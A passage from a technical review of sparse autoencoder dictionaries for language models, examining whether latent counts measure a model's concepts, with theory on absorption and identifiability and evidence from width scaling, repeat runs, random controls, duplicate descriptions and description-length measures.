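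Dorrell checked the condition on a published GPT-2 dictionary. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated it on the kind of text used for training. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so whether two latents form a hierarchy can depend on the text. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active nearly everywhere, including wherever one grammatical latent was active.

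The effect of the penalty on the count isn't always in the same direction. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family of concepts with $k$ children active at once, each differing from the shared parent direction by an amount $\alpha$. Using only the parent direction costs one active latent and leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$, while separate children cost $k$ active latents and leave no error. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the parent alone is cheaper when

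$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two children and 0.28 with ten. *HiPACE* also calls this outcome absorption, although here the parent survives and the children disappear. The same family can therefore take one latent or ten, depending on the penalty.

Adding latents can't separate every hierarchy either. Zhang and colleagues prove that any region where a group of ReLU latents is active must be convex, meaning it contains the line between any two of its points. If activations for dogs lie between those for other animals, no group of ReLU latents can pick out "animals other than dogs", however wide the dictionary is.

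In Dorrell's analysis, the latents of an optimal dictionary keep splitting as it grows until every activation has a latent pointing directly at it from the SAE's offset. Activations in the same direction can share a latent. A further latent can then reduce the loss only if some activation's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set by the sparsity penalty. The dictionary eventually settles, but its final size depends on the penalty and on how many different directions the sample contains. That size would rise with the sample, so it would fail the test for a natural count.

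### When a dictionary has only one solution

The opposing case relies on mathematical results about when sparse data determine the components that make them up. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same directions and scores, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses a standard condition under which an activation determines its feature scores when the feature directions are already known. The condition is that at most $k$ features are active at once and no set of $2k$ feature directions is linearly dependent. If two different sets of scores gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would yield a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out. Learning the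 directions also requires data in which the features appear in enough different combinations.

Peng and colleagues start from the assumption that each activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a set of $M$, with non-negative strengths. They call these features atoms. The atoms' directions must satisfy a sturdier version of the $2k$ condition. Every set of $K$ atoms must also occur together with strengths so varied that the resulting activations don't fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Their first theorem then has three parts:

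- An exact dictionary with $M$ latents and at most $K$ active must consist of the atoms.
- No exact dictionary, of any size, can manage with fewer than $K$ active.
- An exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

If a layer had a million atoms with up to 100 active at once, removing one latent from the dictionary would double the number of active latents needed for some inputs. A dictionary of 999,999 latents could not represent every input with at most 101 active.

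The coloured shapes don't contradict this theorem, because they violate its requirement that strengths vary. When every blue square produces the same activation, one combined latent can replace two atoms, and the second part of the theorem no longer holds. Strengths do vary in language models, which supports applying the theorem to them, but it is much less clear that every set of $K$ features can occur together with enough variation, since many sets would make no sense in any text.

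Features that vary in both directions are another exception, because an SAE with non-negative scores needs a pair of opposite latents for each. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that such pairs put a dictionary outside the standard theory, and they also violate the condition on the atoms' directions. Earlier work discussed by Dorrell found such pairs in Gemma 2 dictionaries, among latents active on 10% to 50% of inputs. Dorrell explains this pattern by analyzing a single varying quantity. With a weak penalty, the best SAE gives the quantity one latent if it is away from its resting value less than half the time, and two otherwise. One feature can therefore go from one latent to two because it became more common.

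### The recovery principle and its reach

Real dictionaries are probably smaller than $M$, and their reconstructions aren't exact. The second theorem of Peng and colleagues covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary of $m$ latents approximately recovers every atom with

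$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on how accurate the recovery has to be, but not on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the guaranteed set grows down the frequency list and nothing drops out of it. The theorem assumes that the SAE allows exactly the right number of active latents, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other.

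This last assumption excludes hierarchies, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children. This version guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs but doesn't fix their directions, because part of the parent's direction can move into the children without changing the reconstruction. The same shift can lower an L1 penalty by silencing the parent. Their loss has no such penalty and only limits the number of active latents, so silencing the parent doesn't lower it. The two theories can therefore both be correct about hierarchies while predicting opposite outcomes for different kinds of SAE.

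The guarantee is weak in size. If the frequency of the $i$th most common atom falls as $i^{-s}$ with $s$ above 1, it covers a number of atoms proportional to

$$m^{1-1/s}$$

With $s=2$ and $C=1$, the guaranteed number is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. With $s$ at or below 1, the guaranteed number doesn't keep growing in this way. The powers that Michaud and colleagues measured for common latents in Gemma 2 are in that range.

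In simulations, SAEs did much better than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues built synthetic data from 4,096 atoms with eight active at a time and trained dictionaries of increasing size. With $s$ at about 1.6 and eight latents allowed, around 95% of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger one.

Other synthetic data have given the opposite result. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on nested features, varying the width, penalty and nesting. None recovered the true dictionary, and none merged the nested features as the optimal solution would. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features. The typical best match between a latent and a true feature had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7. These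 runs covered 10 of 165 planned settings, so they don't show how common the failure is. They still weaken both theories as descriptions of trained dictionaries, since Dorrell's conditions hold at an optimum and the recovery theorem needs a loss close to the optimum.

### Latents that recur in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically for search. They trained TopK dictionaries in nine sizes, doubling from 512 latents to 131,072, on about 90 million embedded texts.

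They called a latent persistent if it had a partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary, with no two latents sharing a partner. They also raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries got wider. To check how this increase affected the results, they retrained three of the smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents and compared them with the same larger ones.

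| Latents | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent: Gemini | Persistent: Nemotron | With 128 active: Gemini | With 128 active: Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary persisted in larger ones, which is a serious problem for the view that larger dictionaries simply replace coarse latents with finer ones. But that was the highest rate among the three sizes. At 32,768 latents, more than half failed to persist, even though they had only two larger dictionaries to match. Ordinary variation between training runs explains some of these failures, since only 54% of the Gemini latents at that size had a match in a second run with a different random seed.

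As the recovery principle predicts, the latents that persisted tended to be the common ones. In the dictionaries with at least 16,384 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was active more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons. The evidence for a fixed set is therefore weakest for rare concepts.

Dictionaries trained on different texts also shared some latents. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five text collections, some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match, depending on the pair. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%, which shows that similar data don't automatically produce the same directions. Even so, changing only the text left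 between 41% and 74% of the dictionaries' latents without a match.

### Parent latents that return

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that a parent latent should disappear at intermediate dictionary sizes and return at larger ones. For example, suppose a "pet" atom has two children, "cat" and "dog". If the dictionary has one latent for this family, the best choice is a blend dominated by "pet", which is active on all pets. With two, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, the dictionary can have separate latents for "pet", "cat" and "dog".

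Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words that start with "a". For each dictionary, they chose the latent that best detected such words and measured how often it was active on words starting with particular two-letter combinations.

| Latents (active at once) | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 (32) | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 (128) | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

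In the middle dictionary, most of those words activated separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead of the general latent. In the largest, the general latent covered all four groups again, alongside the specific ones. For word prefixes, places and biological species, single latents detected both broad and narrow categories best at the two largest dictionary sizes.

However, the largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents per text. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. The parent had gone missing because the sparsity limit was too tight, not because of the dictionary's size. This fits the atomic theory, which requires the right limit, and equally fits Leask and colleagues' explanation that pressure for sparsity produces combined latents.

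The difference in sparsity may explain much of the conflict between the two sets of experiments. The GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold in width, while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues argue that these dictionaries were too sparse, so the "Einstein" latent is a blend of an Einstein atom with atoms for scientists and Germany. If so, a dictionary with enough active latents should represent these atoms separately. In support, the typical cosine between latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 in their dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.01 in their largest one, where the limit on active latents was also twice as high.

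This reply is weak because nobody knows the right limit on active latents for a real model. If researchers can blame any splitting on too few active latents, splitting can never count against the theory. A fair test would have to set the limit by some independent criterion. It would also have to use a language model's internal layers, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step. Embeddings summarise whole texts, while the activations that auditors study change from token to token and have to support the next prediction. Leask and colleagues studied such activations, but only in two small models and with smaller dictionaries than those for Claude.

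### What a cosine of 0.7 lets through

Both sides use the same similarity cutoff. In the example with colours and shapes, the cosine between "blue square" and "blue" is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, which is just above that cutoff. All nine combined latents therefore count as matches for simple ones. A one-to-one matching could pair each of the six simple latents with a different combined latent, giving a persistence rate of 100%, although none of the six exists in the larger dictionary. Stitching would also classify all nine combined latents as redundant. With a cutoff of 0.75, all nine would count as novel.

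The same applies to the pets. The blended family latent has a cosine of 0.87 with "pet plus cat" and 0.82 with the final "pet" latent, so it would count as persistent at every dictionary size, even though no latent responds to all pets at the middle size.

Comparing when latents are active is a better safeguard. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, the activity of "blue" and "blue square" has a correlation of only 0.5. Peng and colleagues also used this measure, with a cutoff of 0.7, and found that 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted at a size of 4,096. Combined latents like "blue square" can't explain most of those matches. For the comparison across training texts, they also discarded every match in which either latent had a second possible partner, and the range barely changed, to between 25% and 57%. The recurrence of common latents therefore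 looks real, though the percentages depend on the measure.

### Distinct latents plotted against width

The combined dictionaries that Bussmann and Leask built for GPT-2 give a rough picture of how the number of distinct latents changes with dictionary width. They started with the 768-latent dictionary and went through the larger ones in order, adding each latent whose cosine similarity with every latent already collected was below 0.7.

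| Largest dictionary included | Latents in all dictionaries so far | Latents collected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2,304 | 1,425 |
| 12,288 | 23,808 | 10,485 |
| 49,152 | 97,536 | about 40,000 |

The collection grew almost in proportion to the width of the largest dictionary and shows no sign of levelling off. This isn't evidence against a fixed set, because the set could be much larger than 49,152. The number of persistent latents in the Gemini dictionaries also grew, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 across the three widths tested, but this doesn't establish a fixed set, because dividing the activations ever more finely could also preserve the most common parts of the division. Both positions predict a rising curve over the range researchers have tested.

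They differ in what should happen to individual latents as the dictionary widens. If there is a fixed set and the sparsity limit suits it, almost every latent that matches an atom should remain, and new latents should mostly match rarer atoms. The curve should then flatten near $M$, with surplus latents dying or duplicating others. More text of the same kind should not move the plateau once the rarest atoms have appeared, and neither should modest changes to the sparsity limit or the similarity cutoff.

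If there is no fixed set of features, larger dictionaries should keep replacing earlier latents with combinations and finer divisions of them. If the feature count levels off, the level should change when the experimenter changes the penalty or the cutoff. Under an L1 penalty, it should also keep rising as the sample grows to include activations in new directions.

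## Repeat runs, random controls and duplicate descriptions

Changing an SAE's width changes what it can find, so a small dictionary and a large one should disagree somewhat. A stricter test keeps the width, the text and its order the same, and changes only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. If latents correspond to features in the model, a second run should find the same ones.

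Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on several language models. On Pythia 160M, a small open model, only 42% of the 32,768 latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other, and on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, only 30% did. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the second run responds to fragments of longer words. An auditor with only the second dictionary could have missed the legal latent.

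### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no fixed order, so anyone comparing two dictionaries must first pair up their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent in one dictionary its own partner in the other and maximizes the total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. It made little difference if they instead matched each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, a simpler method that lets several latents have the same partner.

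The definition of "reproducible" matters more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, identical except for the seed, with 16,384 latents each and 64 active at a time. They compared decoder directions only, again with a cutoff of 0.7, and recorded how often each latent from one run reappeared in the other 95. Their data support at least three counts:

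| Which latents count | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a match in one other run, on average | 75% | 12,300 |
| Those with a match in at least 95% of the other runs ("stable") | 52% | 8,600 |
| Those with a match in more than 5% of the other runs | 90% | 14,800 |

Gerasimov and colleagues call the remaining 10% of latents unstable. Raising the cosine cutoff lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share for every SAE design they tested.

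Additional runs also produce new latents. Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia 160M, each with a dictionary of 32,768 latents. On average, about 35% of a run's latents, or about 11,500, had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Pooling the nine runs would therefore give more than 100,000 distinct latents for the same layer.

### How training settings affect agreement

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of latents active at once. For each setting, they trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents each on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia 70M. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs.

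| Active at once | Latents active often enough to study | Stable latents | Number stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 5,260 |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 4,560 |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 280 |

Dead latents explain only part of the collapse at 256, because only about 16% of the latents still in use were stable. Another reason may be that 256 is the largest number of active latents for which the standard condition for a unique solution can hold in 512 dimensions. With $k$ active latents, that condition requires every set of $2k$ feature directions to be linearly independent.

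Gerasimov and colleagues found the same trend over a less extreme range. The stable share fell from 62% to 50% as they raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80. This complicates the argument by Peng and colleagues that earlier GPT-2 dictionaries blended features because too few latents were active. Allowing more active latents may separate the blends, but it also creates more ways to reconstruct the same activation, and different runs learn different ones.

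SAEs with an L1 penalty agree much better across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues classed 81% of the latents in one such SAE, which had 62 active, as stable and only 0.3% as unstable. However, it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. Agreement between runs also doesn't make a dictionary correct, because an L1 penalty rewards absorption and splitting, so every run could arrive at the same distorted latents.

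The amount of training data also affects whether latents reappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. The share of latents with a strict match in the reference was 2% at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at both sizes. An auditor therefore can't infer from good reconstruction that the latents would reappear. More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

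### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

A latent that doesn't reappear in another run may still represent something real, because two runs can describe the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose one run represents a three-dimensional feature with six latents, pointing both ways along three perpendicular axes. A second run could rotate the axes so that one of them has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the original three. The two latents on that axis would have no match at a cosine cutoff of 0.7, although both dictionaries reconstruct the feature exactly.

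Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for its own. They also built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. Latents for the ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

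In GPT-2, however, the subspace of unstable latents covers 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Some of this gap would appear even with random directions, because there are about five times as many stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

If the explanation is right, it supports a claim that a dictionary covers a certain region of activation space, but it doesn't make the number of latents a reliable count of features. The plane in the synthetic data contained 20 features, and an auditor couldn't work out that number from the plane's two dimensions or from the latents that any one run placed there.

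Unstable latents also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because those are active less often. Removing the unstable ones harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The descriptions of unstable latents were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and the unstable latents were active on about one token in 550, so the results provide little evidence about a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

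### Whether matched latents behave alike

A shared subspace could also produce false matches if a crowded region happens to contain some direction within the cutoff. Lim and colleagues ran two checks for this, and most matches in their experiment look real. They first compared when latents are active. With 64 or 128 active at once, the median correlation in activity was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for second-best matches. They then rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any real correspondence with the other dictionary, and no pair reached a cosine of 0.7.

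A more demanding test is whether matched latents have the same effect on the network. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired latents from different runs on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution and, separately, its partner's, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width, and none passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. The pairs included weak matches as well as strong ones, so the low figure partly reflects latents with no good counterpart.

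A latent can point in nearly the same direction as a feature and still not activate when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a toy network with 22 well-represented features, each matched to a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 were never active. The matching rule ignored sign, so one latent could match two features that point in opposite directions, although it can be active for only one of them. In a published GPT-2 dictionary, a few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A count of "concepts found" based on nearest neighbours would include each of these latents many times.

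### Interpretability scores for untrained networks

Researchers often support a latent count by saying that most of the latents are interpretable. The usual evidence is an automated test in which one language model describes a latent from text that activates it, and a second uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then used this test to score 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings the trained and random models had similar scores, especially the larger models. Scores came close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

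A random network still gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, and traces of that vector remain in later layers. An SAE can therefore find latents for single words. In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Such latents are easy to describe accurately. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few.

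Suppose an audit reports a million latents and finds that 80% of them pass an interpretability test. That gives 800,000 latents whose activity a short description can predict. If an untrained copy of the model gives a similar figure, the auditor can't present the 800,000 as a count of concepts the model has learned. Subtracting the untrained model's figure wouldn't help, because its latents aren't a subset of the trained model's. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find something of interest in trained models, but that the average score is poor evidence that they do.

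Repeat runs distinguish trained models from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that recurred across runs collapsed, although many latents still had high-scoring descriptions. A latent that is both interpretable and reproducible is therefore better evidence of learned structure than one that is only interpretable.

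### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on Gemma 2, using 73,728 latents. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second let the decoder directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third had fixed random encoder directions, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each latent becomes active and what it adds to the reconstruction.

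The version with limited movement came close to ordinary SAEs on most tests. With 160 latents active, its descriptions predicted activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the ordinary SAE and 50% for guessing. In the JumpReLU design, it explained 79% of the variance instead of 85%. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was also free to learn. These scores therefore don't show that random latents are interpretable.

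The fixed encoder is a better test of that. About 30% of its latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 70%. That would be about 22,000 latents in the whole dictionary, or between 17,000 and 27,000 given that only 200 were sampled. Anyone who counted every latent above that score as an interpretable feature would find roughly 22,000 of them in a dictionary whose encoder directions were random and never trained. Some of these latents may still respond to real structure, because the activations come from a trained model and a random direction can pick up part of a common feature.

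Korznikov and colleagues also showed that an SAE can miss most of the features in its data even when it has the right number of latents. They built synthetic data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

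### From latents to distinct descriptions

Even if every latent were reproducible and interpretable, many could have the same description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The experts had used only 235 different descriptions, and 82% of the latents shared a description with at least one other. The description "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents at 18 places in the two models.

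To get from latents to distinct descriptions, let $C(f)$ be the group of all latents with the same description as latent $f$, including $f$ itself. Counting each latent as one divided by the size of its group gives

$$\sum_f \frac{1}{|C(f)|}=\text{number of distinct descriptions}$$

Each of the 101 "plural nouns" latents adds $1/101$, so together they contribute 1 to the total. The 129 latents with unique descriptions contribute 129, and the other 593 fall into 106 groups that contribute 1 each, for a total of 235. McCann proposes correcting interpretability scores with the same division, which would reduce a perfect score for a "plural nouns" latent to less than 0.01.

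The calculation also works in bits. Picking out one of 722 latents takes $\log_2 722\approx 9.50$ bits. If $n_a$ latents have description $a$, someone who knows the description still needs, on average,

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{722}\log_2 n_a\approx 2.85\ \text{bits}$$

to identify the latent. The description therefore supplies 6.65 bits, or 70% of the total.

The ratio of 722 to 235 doesn't carry over to other dictionaries. The labels are mostly about grammar, such as singular subjects and plural verbs, so the sample probably has more repetition than a random one would. The count of 235 could also reasonably be lower or higher. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as two descriptions, but an auditor might well merge them. The experts also noted that some "plural nouns" latents are active mainly in algebra and others in scientific text, and longer descriptions would have separated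 these.

McCann suggests a test for whether a description is specific enough. A judge sees two texts, one that activates only the described latent and one that activates only a similar latent, and uses the description to decide which text activates the described one. A description that fits both latents equally well would score about 50%, even if it predicted the activity of each one perfectly. McCann did not run this test. Merging latents that fail it would sometimes be wrong, since a poor score may only mean that the description is too vague.

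### Adding up dictionaries across a model

The largest totals come from adding up latents over a whole model. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B and described the project as extracting millions of features. The model has 32 layers, and the researchers trained dictionaries for four sites in each: the output of the attention component, the output of the MLP (the other main component of a layer), the residual stream after both, and a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. Each site has a dictionary of 32,768 latents and another of 131,072. The total depends on which of these an auditor includes:

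| Dictionaries included | Total latents |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 21.0 million |
| The wider dictionary at each site | 16.8 million |
| The wider dictionary for each residual stream | 4.2 million |
| The wider dictionary at one site | 131,072 |

The full sum counts some concepts repeatedly because the residual stream carries directions forward from layer to layer. If an early MLP adds a direction for a concept and nothing removes it, that direction can have a latent in the MLP dictionary, another in the transcoder, which reconstructs the same output, and one more in the residual stream of every later layer. Every site also has two dictionaries. A concept with a latent in every dictionary would add 256 to the total even without splitting. If all sites represented the same concepts, with one latent each, there could be at most 131,072 distinct concepts, which is the number of latents in one wide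 dictionary and less than a hundredth of the full sum. Real layers represent different things, so the overlap is smaller than this, but the total doesn't show how much smaller.

Labels repeat even within a single layer. He and colleagues plotted 36 latents related to threats to humanity, taken from three dictionaries for layer 15. The labels include "COVID-19" four times, "Coronavirus" once, "Pandemics" three times, "World War II" three times and "Second World War" once. Merging only identical labels leaves 27. But not every latent in the largest dictionary was a repeat. It had one for Brexit, while the nearest latent in the smaller dictionaries covered historical movements in general.

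Whether to merge latents from different layers that share a description depends on the question. Someone tracing how a model computes an answer needs to keep them separate, since changing a direction in layer 5 and changing it in layer 25 are different interventions. For an auditor claiming a total number of concepts, they are repeats. In McCann's sample, 60 of the 106 descriptions that applied to more than one latent applied to latents in different layers.

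Removing the repeats automatically is difficult. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents with a match in the next layer of GPT-2 were mostly the stable ones, so a sum over layers probably repeats the most reproducible latents most often. Comparing directions may also give misleading results if the dictionaries were trained from the same random seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, which probably contributed to the good matches others had reported between adjacent layers. A safer comparison would use SAEs with different seeds and check that the paired latents are active on the same tokens.

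## Bits and effective counts as replacements for latent counts

Removing duplicates from a latent count requires a judgement about every group of latents that might be duplicates. Description length and effective counts avoid those judgements. Description length is the number of bits needed to describe an activation with an SAE, and an effective count weights latents by their share of the activity. Both can be less sensitive to dictionary width than the raw count, but rare concepts barely affect either.

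### The bits needed to send one activation

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the bits needed to send a token's active latents and their scores to a receiver who has the decoder. If the dictionary has $N$ latents and each score takes $B$ bits, then

$$\text{bits per token}\;\le\;L_0\,(B+\log_2 N)$$

because $\log_2 N$ bits are enough to identify one latent. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 active on an average token and 7 bits per score, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

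| Change to the GPT-2 SAE | Latents | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Twice as many latents | 50,000 | 1,470 |
| One more bit per score | 25,000 | 1,470 |
| As many latents as the largest Claude dictionary | 34 million | 2,081 |
| Twice as many active latents | 25,000 | 2,809 |

Doubling the dictionary at a fixed L0 adds one bit per active latent, which is 65 bits here, or less than 5%, so the bit count is fairly stable when the width changes. But it is proportional to L0, which experimenters choose and usually have to raise to meet a tighter tolerance. It also depends on the code. The formula includes bits for the order of the active latents, which the receiver doesn't need, and a code that ignores the order saves about 300 of the 1,405 bits.

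If the receiver also knows how often each latent is active, the code can be shorter still, and rare latents add almost nothing to its length. Encoding whether a latent is active takes about $3\times10^{-8}$ bits per token on average if the latent is active once in a billion tokens. A million such latents would add about 0.03 bits to a description of roughly a thousand bits. Two dictionaries could therefore have nearly the same description length even if only one had latents for a million rare concepts.

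Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that minimising bits instead of L0 can reduce unnecessary splitting. Take two yes-or-no features, A and B, each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three latents always give a lower L0, but not always a shorter description.

| A and B occur together on | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
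|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.94 | 0.86 |

However, counting bits doesn't always rule out combined latents. In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, the same calculation gives 5.5 bits for the six simple latents and 4.5 for the nine combined ones, although colour and shape are independent. A code designed for inputs with exactly one colour and one shape would take 3.2 bits with either dictionary. The choice of code can therefore determine which dictionary has the shorter description.

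A suitable code can also favour nested concepts, which an L1 penalty breaks up. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare separate latents for "bird" and "generic animal" with a code that sends "animal" first and encodes "bird" only if "animal" is active. The nested code always takes fewer bits, even though more latents are active.

### Whether the shortest description identifies a right size

Under the minimum description length principle, statisticians choose the model that describes the data in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this principle to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. They compared SAEs with different widths and sparsity settings but the same reconstruction error, with scores rounded to about 5 bits. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Narrower SAEs with more active latents had latents for small fragments of digits,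 and wider, sparser SAEs had latents close to whole digits.

These description lengths leave out the bits needed to store the dictionary. That number is fixed, so it becomes negligible per token as the number of tokens grows, but ignoring it makes enormous dictionaries look more efficient than they are. A dictionary with one latent for each activation in a sample of a billion tokens would describe every activation in only about 37 bits, but the dictionary would be as large as the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for a dictionary covering every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but their formula gives about 2,006.

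Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, include the cost of the dictionary. For data with $m$ dimensions and $T$ samples, storing one direction takes roughly

$$\frac{m}{2}\log_2 T\ \text{bits}$$

The cost rises with $T$ because more data make it worth recording the direction more precisely.

Combining this bit count with the scaling formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 gives a rough idea of where the minimum might lie. The table below shows how many active latents would leave 30% of the variance unexplained at each dictionary width, and how many bits per token they would take. It assumes 7 bits per score and a layer of 4,096 dimensions, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's layer width.

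| Latents | Active latents needed | Bits, ignoring the dictionary | Bits, with its cost spread over 40 billion tokens | Bits, with its cost spread over 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83 | 2,240 | 2,240 | 2,240 |
| 16 million | 32 | 990 | 1,020 | 990 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 14 | 520 | 2,320 | 530 |

If the description length excludes the bits needed to specify the dictionary, it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. Including those bits produces a minimum, but the dictionary size at which it occurs depends on the number of tokens. Of the three sizes, 16 million latents gives the shortest description with 40 billion tokens, and a billion latents gives the shortest with 10 trillion. The model and the tolerance are the same in both cases, so the best size can't be the number of concepts in the model.

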